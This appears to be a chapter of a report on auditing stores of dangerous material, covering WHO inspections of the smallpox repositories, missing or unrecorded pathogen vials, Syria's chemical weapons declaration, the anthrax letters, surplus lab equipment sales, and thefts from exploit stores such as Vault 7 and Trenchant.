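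A proposal's stated need for live virus most deserves a challenge, since killed virus is much safer. An automated diagnostic cartridge that CDC tested detected the virus's DNA but missed the whole virus until staff added another liquid to help extract the DNA. That is a good argument for testing with real virus, though killed virus might have revealed the same fault. Another CDC experiment supports using live virus more directly. Three antibodies that attached to virus killed by radiation failed to capture the live virus, so a developer who had tested them only on killed virus would have been misled.

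The approved programme can also serve as a checklist. *Committee on the current state of Research, Development, and Stockpiling* (Lewis, 2023) lists each repository's tasks for 2020 to 2023. CDC was to sequence 40 isolates. VECTOR was to sequence 50 of its remaining 88 and test 15 compounds against live virus, first in cell cultures and later in animals. A CDC study of the candidate drug ST-357 was on hold. An auditor could use this list to work out roughly which withdrawals the freezer log should show, and any vial taken out for ST-357 during the hold would need an explanation.

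She could check in a similar way how much virus the staff had grown. A WHO committee report, quoted in the forum post *One of the CDC's repository freezers for variola virus*, states that in 2020 CDC sequenced 20 specimens without growing any virus from them, and that it put no new seed pools (batches of virus grown to start later experiments) into its working stock between 2020 and 2021. If this is true, the culture records, the orders for cell-culture supplies and the waste logs should all show little or no growth for the sequencing project.

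Outsiders also hold some of the evidence. BioFactura, a company developing smallpox antibodies, sends them to CDC for testing and chose the two antibodies in its final mixture partly because of CDC's results with live virus. Its files should therefore contain results that match some of CDC's withdrawals. Antibody work made up 25 of the 28 uses CDC reported in 2021, so a committee member who wanted to confirm that figure could start by writing to the developers.

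### What WHO's inspectors saw in Atlanta

WHO inspects the repositories under resolution WHA60.1, which the World Health Assembly passed in 2007. WHO's report on its visit to CDC on 8–12 May 2017 describes how these inspections work.

The visit lasted five days. The team spent one of them inspecting the laboratory, its machinery, the specimen store and an isolation hospital for staff who might become infected. CDC let two of the inspectors into the restricted area where it keeps the virus long term. The team also examined the working stock, the stored viral DNA and the logbooks for all these materials. It learned that American regulators verify the inventory every year.

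An earlier team had asked CDC to find a way to record laboratory practice, for example on video, so that later inspectors could compare it with the written procedures. By 2017 CDC was storing security footage for a set period. The inspectors chose a recorded transfer of material out of the laboratory, watched the footage, and found that staff had followed the procedures, including a two-person rule for critical steps.

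The inspectors chose the clip, so CDC could not pick one that showed its most careful staff on their best day. But a transfer is a short, formal event, and watching one gives little idea of what happens during a long experiment. CDC also keeps footage only for a limited time, so inspectors who come every two years may find that it has already erased the footage they want.

The inspectors grade what they find:

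- An observation is a remark, often praise for good practice.
- A priority 1 finding means that an improvement is advisable.
- A priority 2 finding means that the laboratory has to put something right in good time.
- A priority 3 finding means that it has to act immediately.

The 2017 team made three priority 2 findings and no priority 3 findings. One of the three was that trainees had signed their training records but trainers had not always done so. A trainee's signature alone is weak evidence that the training took place. The team asked CDC for a plan of action within 30 days of receiving the report and noted that CDC remained responsible for the virus.

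Two representatives of VECTOR attended as observers but had to leave while the team held private discussions and when it delivered its results. WHO invites them to help the repositories learn from each other and to show that it treats both alike. The arrangement also lets someone from each country go inside the other's repository, which may reassure a suspicious government more than a WHO report would.

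The inspection protocol is based on a European standard for managing risk in laboratories. Its 16 headings include staff training, protective clothing, waste, transport and security. One covers the inventory, but none covers whether the experiments matched the projects that WHO had approved, and the 2017 report describes no such comparison. The advisory committee reads plans and results but does not check the freezer log. It also oversees the inspections, so it could add this check with little effort by giving each team the list of approved projects and asking it to trace ten withdrawals from the freezer to a result.

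### The most recent visits

Inspectors visited VECTOR from 3 to 8 November 2025 and CDC from 27 April to 1 May 2026, according to WHO's list of inspections. At CDC in Atlanta, they again reviewed documents, toured the facility and talked to staff. WHO (2026) reports that CDC continued to meet international biosafety and biosecurity standards and that nothing needed immediate correction. The inspectors did identify areas to strengthen and asked for another action plan.

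The November visit was the first to VECTOR since October 2023. The 2023 inspection found that the repository met international standards and that the virus was stored safely, according to the director-general's report. WHO's list shows no other visit to VECTOR in the four years and eight months after February 2019, although a resolution calls for one every two years. WHO had postponed its inspections because of COVID-19, and a visit it then planned for December 2021 is not on the list.

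WHO usually inspects during the annual maintenance shutdown, after staff have decontaminated the laboratory, because inspectors can then enter areas that are difficult to reach while people are handling live virus. This timing makes sense if the main worry is a leaking filter. However, because the laboratory was not operating, the 2017 team saw no practical work. The holder also knows roughly when the inspectors will come and has months to tidy up. A short additional visit during an experiment would provide evidence that a shutdown inspection can't, even if the inspectors only watched through a window or a live camera.

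The public sees less than the inspectors do. The 2007 resolution calls for WHO to publish its reports after "appropriate scientific and security redaction". Some secrecy is necessary, because a full account of the locks and alarms would help a thief. But a reader outside WHO can't tell whether the inspectors found nothing of interest about use or WHO removed what they found. Publication can also be slow. The report on the May 2022 visit to CDC has a 2024 reference number (WHO, 2024).

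WHO's documents give inconsistent dates for these visits. The director-general's report of January 2024 mentions an inspection of CDC in May 2023, but the list has visits in May 2022 and May 2024 and none in between. A later progress report by WHO (2025) puts the 2023 visit to VECTOR in September, while the list has 2–7 October. These are almost certainly clerical errors. An auditor who compares records will find many more errors than lies, and she needs a quick way to resolve the errors so that she has time for other work.

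Together, the inspections are fairly strong evidence that both laboratories store the virus securely and manage it competently. The published evidence on how they use it consists mostly of what the laboratories have told the committee, plus one piece of video that the inspectors chose themselves.

### Whether to keep the virus at all

In 1996 the Assembly set June 1999 as the date for destroying the virus, according to WHO's history of the debate. Its member governments have put off destruction ever since and keep extending the research.

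The 2011 Assembly was one of the more contentious. The United States and Russia wanted to wait five years before setting a date for destroying the stocks. Iran led the opposition, arguing that the virus could fall into the wrong hands and that scientists could now develop vaccines and drugs without it, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Can Keep Smallpox* (2011). CIDRAP's *WHA delays decision on smallpox virus destruction* reports that, by an American official's count, 27 other countries co-sponsored his side's proposal and seven others spoke for Iran's position. The Assembly postponed the matter for three years and reaffirmed that the stocks should be destroyed once crucial research allowed member states to agree on a date.

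Supporters of destroying the virus can cite the laboratory inspections. Before the 2024 Assembly, the People's Health Movement, a network of health activists, noted that inspectors keep finding things to improve, so the repositories are not free of risk. It also argued that if governments had destroyed the virus in 1996, nobody could now rebuild it, because nobody had yet sequenced it. The second argument is mistaken, since scientists had published complete genomes by the mid-1990s.

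The main reason given for keeping the smallpox virus is to develop drugs and vaccines. The National Academies (2024) concluded that developing better diagnostics, vaccines and treatments requires live virus. Drugs can't be tested on smallpox patients because there are none, so laboratory tests against the real virus are some of the best evidence that a drug would work.

Both sides cite synthetic biology, the construction of genes and genomes from chemicals, in their arguments. In 2014 CDC's Inger Damon and her co-authors wrote that such methods made the final destruction of smallpox virus "problematic", according to The Scientist. In 2016 scientists told WHO's committee that they had built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from scratch. Supporters of keeping the stocks argue that if someone could recreate the virus, the world should keep working on defences. But the same methods make it less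 risky to destroy the stocks, because governments could have the virus rebuilt if they badly needed it, provided they changed WHO's rule against doing so.

The committee's view of what the research needs has changed. In 2018 most members saw no need for live virus in vaccine work beyond the studies already approved, and members were divided over diagnostics. Most still wanted it for work on antiviral drugs, especially to develop a second drug that worked differently from tecovirimat, which the FDA had just approved. The FDA approved one, brincidofovir, in 2021. In October 2023, however, the committee said that safety concerns might limit brincidofovir's use and that the virus had become resistant in some mpox patients on long courses of tecovirimat. It called for more drugs, which it said would take time, and for further work on vaccines. Late that year CDC obtained approval for a new project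 on an mRNA vaccine.

A critic could say that the committee finds a new reason whenever an old one no longer applies. Its members could answer that the facts changed. They learned from the mpox epidemic that began in 2022 how the drugs perform in thousands of patients, and Hutson estimates that resistance appeared in between 1 and 4.5 per cent of those treated with tecovirimat. That answer is reasonable for drugs but less convincing for vaccines, because the committee had said five years earlier that approved vaccine studies were enough.

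WHO's page on the committee describes the Assembly's May 2024 decision as endorsing continued retention. The 2025 progress report is more restrained, stating that member states "noted" that the research had brought benefits during mpox emergencies and should be accessible to all, and that work on countermeasures should continue. In November 2024 the committee advised scientists to minimize any use of live virus for diagnostics.

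The next review, due by 2029, will be easier if each project has a result that would end it. CDC's tests of tecovirimat have one. CDC had tested eight of the 12 known variants of the viral protein that the drug targets, and it planned to test two newly found ones in 2024. Sequencing has fallen behind schedule. In 2021 both repositories said they could finish within 12 to 24 months, but in October 2023 the committee was still asking them to complete the work. Work on "additional antiviral drugs" has no such end point, because it would always be possible to look for another drug.

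If governments choose destruction, outsiders can watch. In January 2014, WHO staff, a member of the advisory committee and other witnesses watched South Africa destroy its cloned fragments of the virus's DNA. They could confirm that those fragments no longer existed, but had to rely on South Africa's records to know whether there were any others.

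## When records and stock disagree

Most gaps between records and stock turn out to be clerical errors. The holder still has to treat each one as a possible theft at first, because evidence disappears quickly. The holder also has to reach a conclusion eventually, even if nobody finds the missing item.

### From a gap to an explanation

Suppose the hypothetical anthrax laboratory counts its vials on 10 January 2028. After a year of monthly tests it should have 28 of its 40 vials left, but staff find 27. The laboratory has to explain even one missing vial, whereas a plutonium accountant could attribute a small discrepancy to measurement error.

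The laboratory should first stop all withdrawals, limit access to the people doing the count, and copy the inventory, the door records and the video. The copies are urgent because security systems erase old footage, and a well-meaning colleague might "correct" the inventory to match the freezer, removing the best clue to what went wrong.

Two people then recount the vials, and at least one of them should not work with the collection. They also check neighbouring boxes and the working stock, in case someone put a missing vial back in the wrong place. They note anything that is not on the list. If one vial is missing and another is unlisted, the unlisted vial may be the missing one with the wrong label.

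If the recount confirms the gap, the investigators look for the most recent date on which somebody saw the missing vial. An inventory printed in December doesn't show that anyone saw it that month if staff copied the list from November's. If a full count on 30 September found all 31 expected vials, the vial disappeared in the following 102 days, and the investigators can concentrate on the withdrawals, door records and waste from that period.

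To separate a clerical error from a loss, the investigators list the innocent explanations and look for the traces each would have left. If the December test failed and a scientist used a second vial without logging it, the notebook should show two attempts, and the steriliser log may show an extra load. If someone dropped the vial, there should be an accident report. The investigators need positive evidence for whichever explanation they choose, because "we probably used it" is the easiest account for everyone to accept, even if someone stole the vial.

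The laboratory should tell the regulator about a gap between records and stock as soon as a recount confirms it, even if the cause is still unknown. The investigation also needs a deadline, after which someone outside the laboratory takes over any gap that remains unexplained. Otherwise staff can keep searching for months, hoping they will never have to report anything.

The last step is to close the case and state how certain the conclusion is. Four verdicts would cover most cases:

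| Verdict | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| Found | The vial itself, with a test to confirm what it contains |
| Accounted for | A record from the time that shows staff used or destroyed it |
| Probably destroyed | A plausible explanation, but no direct record |
| Unexplained | Nothing that favours one explanation over another |

The laboratory then corrects its inventory with a new, dated entry that refers to the investigation and leaves the old figure legible. If someone just changes 28 vials to 27, the next auditor will find that the records match the stock and won't learn that a vial went missing.

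### The duty to report in the United States

In the United States, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Notification of theft, loss, or release* requires anyone who discovers the theft or loss of a select agent to notify CDC or APHIS and the appropriate law enforcement agencies immediately, even if the laboratory cannot yet explain it. Telephone, fax or email is acceptable for the first report, which gives the agent and strain, the estimated amount, and the location and approximate time of the loss. A completed form must follow within seven days. The duty to report applies even if the laboratory has since recovered the agent or knows who took it.

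A loss means any failure to account for an agent, so a laboratory must report a missing vial even if it has no sign that the vial left the building. It must also report a release, which means that an agent has escaped primary containment or a worker may have been exposed.

In 2024 the Federal Select Agent Program received nine reports of losses, 273 of releases and none of thefts. It had 230 registered organisations at the end of that year, but 190 of the releases came from unregistered ones, such as laboratories that test patients' specimens. The programme passed all nine loss reports to the FBI. One laboratory later recovered its missing agent. The programme attributed the other eight losses to record-keeping, such as when staff used or destroyed an agent without updating the inventory. It also referred one organisation for further investigation because it had not followed the rules on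 inventories and records.

The figures for 2018 were similar. A report to Congress from the Federal Select Agent Program (2022) lists eight losses, 193 releases and no thefts, and says that the FBI found no criminal connection in any of the losses.

These figures suggest that a reported loss in a registered laboratory is usually a paperwork failure. They are weaker evidence about theft, because laboratories can report only the losses they notice. The 2024 report also doesn't show which of the eight clerical explanations were based on records from the time and which were only the most likely explanation. If reported losses rose next year, it might be because laboratories had begun to count more carefully.

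Surplus stock can be a security problem too. In 2024 the programme told the FBI about two discoveries of agents that were outside registered space or not listed in the inventory. Laboratories have been reporting such discoveries on the form for thefts, losses and releases. According to Learn Laws, CDC and APHIS proposed a new form in September 2026 to replace it for discoveries, and anyone who found an agent would have to report it, whether or not they were registered. Separate reports should at least make it easier to see how often forgotten stock is found.

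### Stock that was on no list

On 1 July 2014, FDA staff clearing a cold-storage room on the NIH campus in Maryland found a forgotten collection of 327 vials in 12 boxes, many labelled with the names of diseases such as dengue and Q fever. Six were labelled variola, the virus that causes smallpox, and another ten had unclear labels that suggested they might contain it too. CDC found smallpox DNA in the six labelled vials. After about 60 years in storage, virus from two of them still grew in culture. CDC destroyed the smallpox vials in February 2015 while WHO representatives watched.

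NIH then searched its other laboratories and found more unregistered dangerous material, including a bottle of ricin about a century old. That search was probably the most useful part of the response, because staff who had forgotten one room might well have forgotten others. GAO examined the policies of eight departments and 15 of their agencies that own high-containment laboratories, and found gaps well beyond NIH. It made 33 recommendations, including that departments add missing elements to their policies and report oversight results to senior officials.

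The inventory at the Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, was badly incomplete. In January 2009 a check of one box found 20 vials of Venezuelan equine encephalitis virus, which causes inflammation of the brain, but the records listed only 16. The commander suspended most research in February so that staff could count everything. The count took about four months and found more than 9,200 unrecorded vials in a stock of some 70,000, or roughly one in eight. Many had belonged to scientists who had since left, and some dated from the Korean War. Staff added the useful samples to the inventory and destroyed about half of the unrecorded vials.

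The institute had also had the opposite problem in 2008, when a scientist who took over a departed colleague's collection could not find three vials of the same virus. Army criminal investigators found no evidence of a crime and thought the vials had probably been lost when a freezer failed and staff destroyed its contents without recording them. This case falls under "probably destroyed" in the table.

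Although there were only four surplus vials, they showed that the institute could not trust its list. The commander could have added them to the database in an afternoon and carried on. Stopping work for months instead was expensive and delayed research on vaccines and treatments, but without a full count the institute would not have known about the other 9,200.

### Listed stock that nobody could find

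In 2021, the public health virology laboratory in Queensland, Australia, lost track of virus vials that were listed in its records. ABC News Australia's *Investigation launched into Queensland lab breach* (2024) reports that this apparently happened after a freezer broke down. InDaily Queensland's *Infectious virus samples missing after state lab bungle* (2024) adds that, according to the health minister, someone had moved the samples without the appropriate paperwork. Almost 100 of the vials held Hendra virus, which spreads from horses to people and is often fatal. The rest held hantavirus or lyssaviruses, the group that includes rabies.

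The Queensland laboratory discovered during an audit in August 2023 that virus samples were missing, according to Fact Crescendo's *Missing Virus Samples from Queensland Lab Explained*. The public learned of it 16 months later, when the Queensland Government announced an inquiry in *Crisafulli Government launches Part 9 Investigation into Virology Laboratory breach* (2024). The next day, the health minister told parliament that "up to 323 vials" were unaccounted for and that a retired Supreme Court judge would lead the investigation (Nicholls, 2024, *Virology Laboratory, Biosecurity Breach Investigation*). The final report was due by 30 June 2025 unless the department agreed to another date, according to the terms of reference in Queensland Health's *Health Service Investigation*.

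Queensland Health released the results of its *Investigation into Public Health Virology Laboratory* on 3 September 2025. The investigators thought it unlikely that anyone had lost or stolen the samples, and blamed the gap on badly kept records. They also found that the breach had not harmed staff or the public or put them at risk. The department accepted all the recommendations.

"Unlikely" is an honest statement of confidence, since staff had not kept the records that could have settled the matter. But under the American definition, failing to account for an agent is a loss, so the samples could not be both unaccounted for and probably not lost. Hendra virus was on the US list of select agents in 2024, so a registered American laboratory with the same gap would have had to call the authorities immediately. The authorities might have reached the same conclusion, but they could have questioned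 staff much earlier.

The Institut Pasteur in Paris had a similar gap. During a routine inventory in January 2014, it could not find 29 boxes containing 2,349 tubes of material from the SARS virus, which had killed almost 800 people in 2002–03. The institute searched for weeks before telling the French medicines agency in April. The agency then sent inspectors, and the institute announced the loss.

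Independent experts had judged that the tubes could not infect anyone, partly because the SARS virus does not survive long in poor storage conditions. That judgement did not help anyone find the tubes. A laboratory should report whether missing material is dangerous separately from whether it has been accounted for, because if somebody could remove 29 boxes of harmless tubes without leaving a record, the same could happen to dangerous ones.

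### A state's incomplete declaration

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack on the Damascus suburb of Ghouta, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. International inspectors supervised the removal and destruction of that stock. From 2014, however, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) said it could not confirm that the declaration was accurate or complete. Its staff kept finding gaps and inconsistencies, and Syria amended the declaration repeatedly. Ten years later, 19 of the 26 issues the staff had raised were still open.

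Destroying everything on the list could not resolve those issues, because the inspectors also needed production records and access to people who had worked in the programme, and Bashar al-Assad's government controlled both. His government fell in December 2024, and the new authorities let in OPCW teams from March 2025. The teams visited declared and suspected sites, took samples and collected documents. In 2025 the OPCW said more than 100 places might have been involved in the programme, several times the number Assad's government had declared.

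The extra sites made checking the declaration closer to compiling a new inventory. By March 2026 the OPCW (2026) had begun a "comprehensive reassessment" of the programme, which included a complete inventory of its sites, equipment and munitions. Inspectors were also interviewing former chemical weapons experts. Global Issues' *Syria signals renewed cooperation on chemical weapons destruction* (2026) reported that the organisation's executive council had endorsed destroying weapons on site where conditions required it.

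The largest find came in May 2026, when a team searched what the OPCW called "high-priority undeclared locations" (Arab News, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). The team found more than 70 rockets and bombs and ingredients for sarin, according to Štandard's *OPCW finds undeclared chemical weapons in Syria*. Some of the munitions were of the type used at Ghouta. Syrian authorities detained 18 people suspected of involvement in the programme.

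The OPCW's director-general, Fernando Arias, said the discovery of undeclared chemical weapons in Syria confirmed that the old government had withheld information and tried to mislead his staff (Arab News' *What the discovery of Assad-era chemical weapons means for Syria*). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the discovery "momentous" at the Security Council on 4 June. According to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), she credited the new government with giving inspectors access to sites and the documents that made the find possible. Syria must now formally declare the weapons and destroy them under inspection, and Nakamitsu said inspectors still need to visit more sites.

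The inspectors turned out to be right in refusing to call the declaration complete. For ten years Assad's government could complain that nobody had proved anything, and the OPCW indeed had no hidden bomb to show. But if the inspectors had closed the case in 2016, after the declared stock was destroyed, the new government would have inherited a record listing Syria as free of chemical weapons, and might have taken much longer to start looking for them.

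### The flask and the anthrax letters

Someone can also use a registered stock with a known custodian to commit a crime. In September and October 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI investigation involved more than 10,000 witnesses, 80 searches and scientific work at 29 laboratories, according to Fox News.

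The spores were of the Ames strain, which a number of laboratories kept for research. Most grew into colonies that looked alike, but a small minority formed unusual ones. Scientists identified mutations behind the unusual colonies and developed tests for four of those mutations. The FBI then collected more than 1,000 samples of the strain from laboratories in the United States and abroad. Eight had all four mutations, and the FBI traced all eight to one flask at Fort Detrick, known as RMR-1029. Its custodian was Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines.

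Investigators used the flask's own record of withdrawals to see which experiments and laboratories had officially received spores, including one laboratory outside Fort Detrick. This helped them work out who might have had access, but the record could not rule out unrecorded withdrawals.

Measuring what was left in the flask would not have settled the matter either, because the amount missing could have been far smaller than the amount in the letters. A National Research Council committee later concluded that the spores in the letters had not come directly from the flask. If the flask was their source, someone had taken spores from it and grown more.

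The FBI relied on other evidence to link the flask to a suspect. It said it had investigated everyone with access and excluded all but Ivins. Door records showed that he had spent unusually long evenings in the laboratory shortly before the letters were mailed, and investigators did not accept his explanation. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him. In February 2010 the Justice Department closed the case and concluded that he had acted alone. No court tested that conclusion, and some of his colleagues rejected it.

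In its 2011 review of the science, the committee found the genetic evidence consistent with an origin in the flask but not conclusive. The same mutations could have arisen separately in another culture, and the FBI had not fully examined that possibility. The committee concluded that the science alone could not establish where the spores had come from. It did not judge whether Ivins was guilty, so its report does not strengthen or weaken the rest of the FBI's case.

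One of the committee's criticisms was that the FBI had asked laboratories to prepare and send in their own samples. Ivins supplied samples from the flask twice in 2002, and only the first had the mutations. The Justice Department accused him of trying to mislead investigators with the second, but a small sample might also have missed the rare variants by chance. IAEA inspectors take their own samples from nuclear plants, and if FBI scientists had done the same at Fort Detrick, there would have been much less to dispute.

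### Selling the equipment

A laboratory that has destroyed or transferred its last vial still has machines that someone else could use to work with pathogens. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness*, published in September 2026, examined how the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Agriculture dispose of equipment they no longer need. They sold 1,316 pieces of laboratory equipment in fiscal years 2022 to 2025. GAO found that nine of these, all freeze dryers or mass spectrometers, were on the Commerce Control List, which names goods that need special care before export because of their possible military uses. The buyers were individuals and companies in the United States and Canada, and some appeared to be resellers.

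Federal rules required the departments to tell the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages such sales, that the nine items were on the list, but they did not. GAO found that the HHS policy left out this requirement and that GSA's computer system had no standard place to enter the information. A buyer might therefore not have known that a machine was subject to export controls.

Neither department had assessed whether its sales could help someone make a biological weapon, partly because staff had concentrated on decontamination. Decontamination protects the next user from infection, but a clean freeze dryer is just as useful for making a weapon. GAO posed as buyers under false identities, including a non-profit organisation, to test the system. It acquired four pieces of equipment that experts said could pose a biosecurity risk.

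The House Energy and Commerce Committee, whose leaders had requested the report, announced that the sales had exposed the country to a "severe bioterrorism threat" (*Watchdog Report Requested by E&C Leaders Finds Disposal of High-Risk Laboratory Equipment*). The nine sales don't support so strong a claim, because they are less than 1 per cent of the total and selling a machine to a reseller is not evidence that anyone misused it. The four undercover purchases are more serious because they show that a buyer with a false identity could buy the equipment.

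GAO recommended a standard way to flag controlled items in GSA's system, a revised HHS policy, and regular risk assessments at both departments. CIDRAP's *Feds sold lab equipment that exposed US to ‘severe bioterrorism threat’* reports that the three agencies generally agreed. An auditor accounting for a laboratory's pathogens could also ask for its equipment list and check where each controlled item went.

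### How the problems came to light

| Case | What brought it to light | Who found it |
|---|---|---|
| Fort Detrick, unrecorded vials | A check of one box, then a full count | Staff |
| Fort Detrick, three missing vials | A new scientist took over a collection | Staff |
| NIH smallpox vials | A laboratory prepared to move | Staff |
| Queensland | An audit two years after a freezer failure | Staff |
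| Institut Pasteur | A routine inventory | Staff |
| Syria | A change of government and new searches | International inspectors |
| Anthrax letters | The attacks themselves | FBI |
| Equipment sales | A review requested by Congress | GAO |

Routine counts revealed the gaps in Queensland and Paris, and a check of a single box led to the full count at Fort Detrick. The NIH vials weren't on any list, so they stayed hidden until somebody had to empty the room. A regulator could look for unlisted material by occasionally asking a laboratory to go through one storage room shelf by shelf and identify everything in it.

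Equipment failure caused more discrepancies than it revealed. Staff who are trying to save samples from a warming freezer have little time for paperwork, and any gap in the records may go unnoticed until the next count. The Queensland case is a good argument for counting stock within a few days of any emergency move, while staff still remember what they put where. US guidance does not always suggest this.

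The cases are not a representative sample, so the table cannot show which method finds the most problems. Five of the eight come from the United States, where Congress and the press push agencies to publish their failures. Famous diseases are also over-represented, because a lost box of an obscure plant pathogen rarely makes the news. Careless holders probably are too, because they leave gaps that a colleague can find. If someone had taken a vial from the unrecorded stock at Fort Detrick before 2009, it would have left no gap in the Army's count.

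## Auditing stores of malware and exploits

A thief can copy an exploit and leave the original in place, so an auditor has to concentrate on who opened the files and where any copies went.

Security companies keep malware (harmful software) to train their detection tools and to recognise old attacks when they return. Criminals already have most of these samples, so a leak usually does little extra harm. Intelligence agencies keep details of zero-days, and exploits built on them, so they can get into a target's phone or computer. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about and so has had no days to fix. A few companies build intrusion tools and sell them to governments.

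Once a software maker learns of a zero-day, it can fix the flaw, and the exploit gradually stops working. Exploit holders therefore have their own strong reason to prevent leaks, which also makes them reluctant to show an auditor what they have.

### Hashes as labels for files

A cryptographic hash identifies a file and is much harder to fake than the label on a vial. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, which is always 64 characters long for the widely used SHA-256 function. Changing one letter in the file produces a completely different string. Finding two files with the same SHA-256 hash by trial and error would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts, far more than any computer could make.

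The holder records the hash of each tool when it enters the store. At the audit, a program calculates the hashes again and compares them with the list. It can check 5,000 ordinary files in minutes, so the auditor doesn't need to pick a sample as she would with vials. The program would also detect a dummy file substituted for a tool, because its hash would not match.

An auditor could look for stolen copies by searching staff laptops or a leaked archive for files whose hashes match those of the stored files, but this would find only exact copies. If a thief deletes one comment from the code, the hash changes and the exploit still works. Some programs score how similar two files are and can catch small edits, though they also produce false matches and may miss a rewritten exploit.

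A holder can also register a secret document without revealing it by publishing its hash, a method called a hash commitment. When the holder later releases the document, anyone can calculate its hash and confirm that the text has not changed. The holder should add random data to a short document before hashing it, since otherwise an outsider could guess the text and check the guess against the published hash. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic claimed thousands of findings by its Mythos Preview model. It held back more than 99 per cent of them under hash commitments, according to Sonatype's *The AI Vulnerability Storm* (2026).

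A government could give an inspector a list of hashes for its exploits in the same way, and the inspector couldn't use the list to attack anyone. But the government could leave an exploit off the list, so the list wouldn't be evidence that the government had declared all its exploits.

### Following access and movement

The other controls limit who can copy a file, or leave a record when someone does.

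| Control | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Named accounts | Which account opened a file, and when | Who was at the keyboard, and what they did with the file |
| Separate stores | The most that one account could have taken | Whether anyone took it |
| Tamper-evident log | Whether someone changed or deleted old entries | Events that the system never recorded |
| Isolated machines | That outsiders had no direct internet route to the files | Copying by someone in the room |
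| Periodic renewal of access | Who still claims to need a tool, and why | Whether the claim is true |

In a tamper-evident log, each new entry includes the hash of the entry before it. If someone deletes the record of a download, the hash in the next entry no longer matches the entry before it. An administrator could hide the deletion by recalculating all the later hashes, so the system should send its latest hash to an outside party at short intervals, such as every hour. The administrator could then rewrite at most the last hour of entries without being caught.

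Renewal works like the end date in the anthrax laboratory's declaration. If an analyst needs a phone exploit for an operation that ends in June, her access lapses on 30 June unless her supervisor gives a new reason. The auditor can check that reason against the records of current operations.

The controls are most useful in combination. Suppose an agency divides 200 tools equally among ten separate stores, and an analyst has access to one store but needs only two of its 20 tools for her task. An auditor who sees in the log that she copied 18 to a portable drive can ask her why. If the agency kept all 200 together and logged nothing, it could not tell after a theft whether the thief had taken two tools or all of them.

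### What the CIA could not reconstruct

The CIA was in roughly that position in March 2017, when WikiLeaks, a website that publishes leaked documents, announced that it had the agency's hacking tools, a collection it called "Vault 7". The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) described the incident as the largest data loss in the agency's history. Senator Ron Wyden later obtained a redacted copy of the report, according to Roll Call's *CIA suffered historic data loss from lax cybersecurity, report says* (2020).

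The task force judged that a CIA employee had stolen between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes of data in spring 2016. Investigators could not be more precise because the software development network that held the tools had no monitoring of user activity.

The agency also had not divided most of its sensitive cyber weapons into compartments, which would have limited each person to the tools they needed. Users shared administrators' passwords, so even a good log might not have shown who was using an account. The agency had no effective controls on removable drives, and old data remained available to users indefinitely.

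The CIA learned of the theft only from WikiLeaks' announcement, about a year later. The task force wrote that the agency might still have been unaware of the loss if a hostile state had taken the data and published nothing. It said the same was true of the vast majority of data on the agency's mission systems, the computers that individual units ran for their own work.

The network had passed its official certification and met all the agency's requirements at the time, so an auditor who checked it only against those requirements would have reported no problem. Auditors also need to ask whether the requirements would let anyone detect copying.

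One folder, called Gold, contained final versions of the tools and had better protection. The task force concluded with "moderate confidence" that WikiLeaks did not have it, because its several terabytes would have been harder to take and because WikiLeaks had published older versions of tools when the newer ones in Gold were easier to use. Those are sensible reasons, but the upper estimate of how much was stolen was large enough to include the folder. An access log would have been much better evidence than guesses based on what WikiLeaks chose to publish.

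The task force recommended separating the tools, the people and the knowledge needed to use them, and strictly enforcing the rule that staff see only what their work requires. It also criticised the unit for not preparing to limit the damage if its tools leaked. Such preparation matters more for exploits than for most dangerous stocks, because a holder that discovers a theft can tell the software's maker, which can then fix the flaw. An auditor should ask who would be responsible for telling the maker and how soon they would do it.

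In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer, of the theft. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for that and other crimes.

### The manager who oversaw the investigation

Trenchant, a subsidiary of the US defence contractor L3Harris, kept its exploits on a network with no internet connection. Its general manager, Peter Williams, still stole them by copying files to a portable hard drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025). He then moved the files to his own computer and removed anything that pointed to him or to Trenchant. Those edits would also have changed the files' hashes.

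Between April 2022 and June 2025, Williams sold eight exploits or exploit components to a Russian broker. Zetter Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything* identifies the broker as Operation Zero. His contracts were worth more than $4 million in cryptocurrency, of which he collected about $1.3 million. Trenchant had intended the software only for the US government and selected allies.

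Trenchant learned of the theft in October 2024, when the FBI told it that a foreign broker had some of its code. The company opened an internal inquiry and put Williams, newly promoted to general manager, in charge of the person conducting it. The inquiry found no breach of the secure network, except that a former employee had improperly connected an isolated device to the internet.

In February 2025 Williams told a Trenchant developer by video call that the company was suspending him. Trenchant later fired the developer, and colleagues told him that the company suspected him of stealing exploits for Google's Chrome browser. He denied it, saying he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to Chrome exploits.

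Williams was also a "super user" of the secure network, able to see all its activity, logs and data. He may not have needed to alter a log, since he supervised the person investigating the leak. In July 2025 he told FBI agents that an insider could most easily have taken the code on a phone or an external drive. He confessed on 6 August, after they confronted him with payment receipts, his contracts with the broker and evidence of his anonymous email accounts, none of which an audit of Trenchant's network alone would have found.

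Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. On 24 February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* (2026). He must also pay $10 million to Trenchant and L3Harris, on top of an earlier $1.3 million, according to Zetter Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*. Prosecutors had asked for $35 million, based on Williams's estimate of what two of the tools were worth.

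Prosecutors said the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices. Williams's lawyer replied that the tools were commercial products, not classified ones, and that nobody had shown he knew or intended that they would reach the Russian government. The lawyer's points affect how serious the crime was, but an auditor would not have to settle them, because selling the tools to a Russian broker was outside their declared purpose regardless of what the broker did with them.

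Williams also knew he could not control where the code went. After recognising some of it in the hands of a South Korean broker, he still made at least one more sale to the Russian broker.

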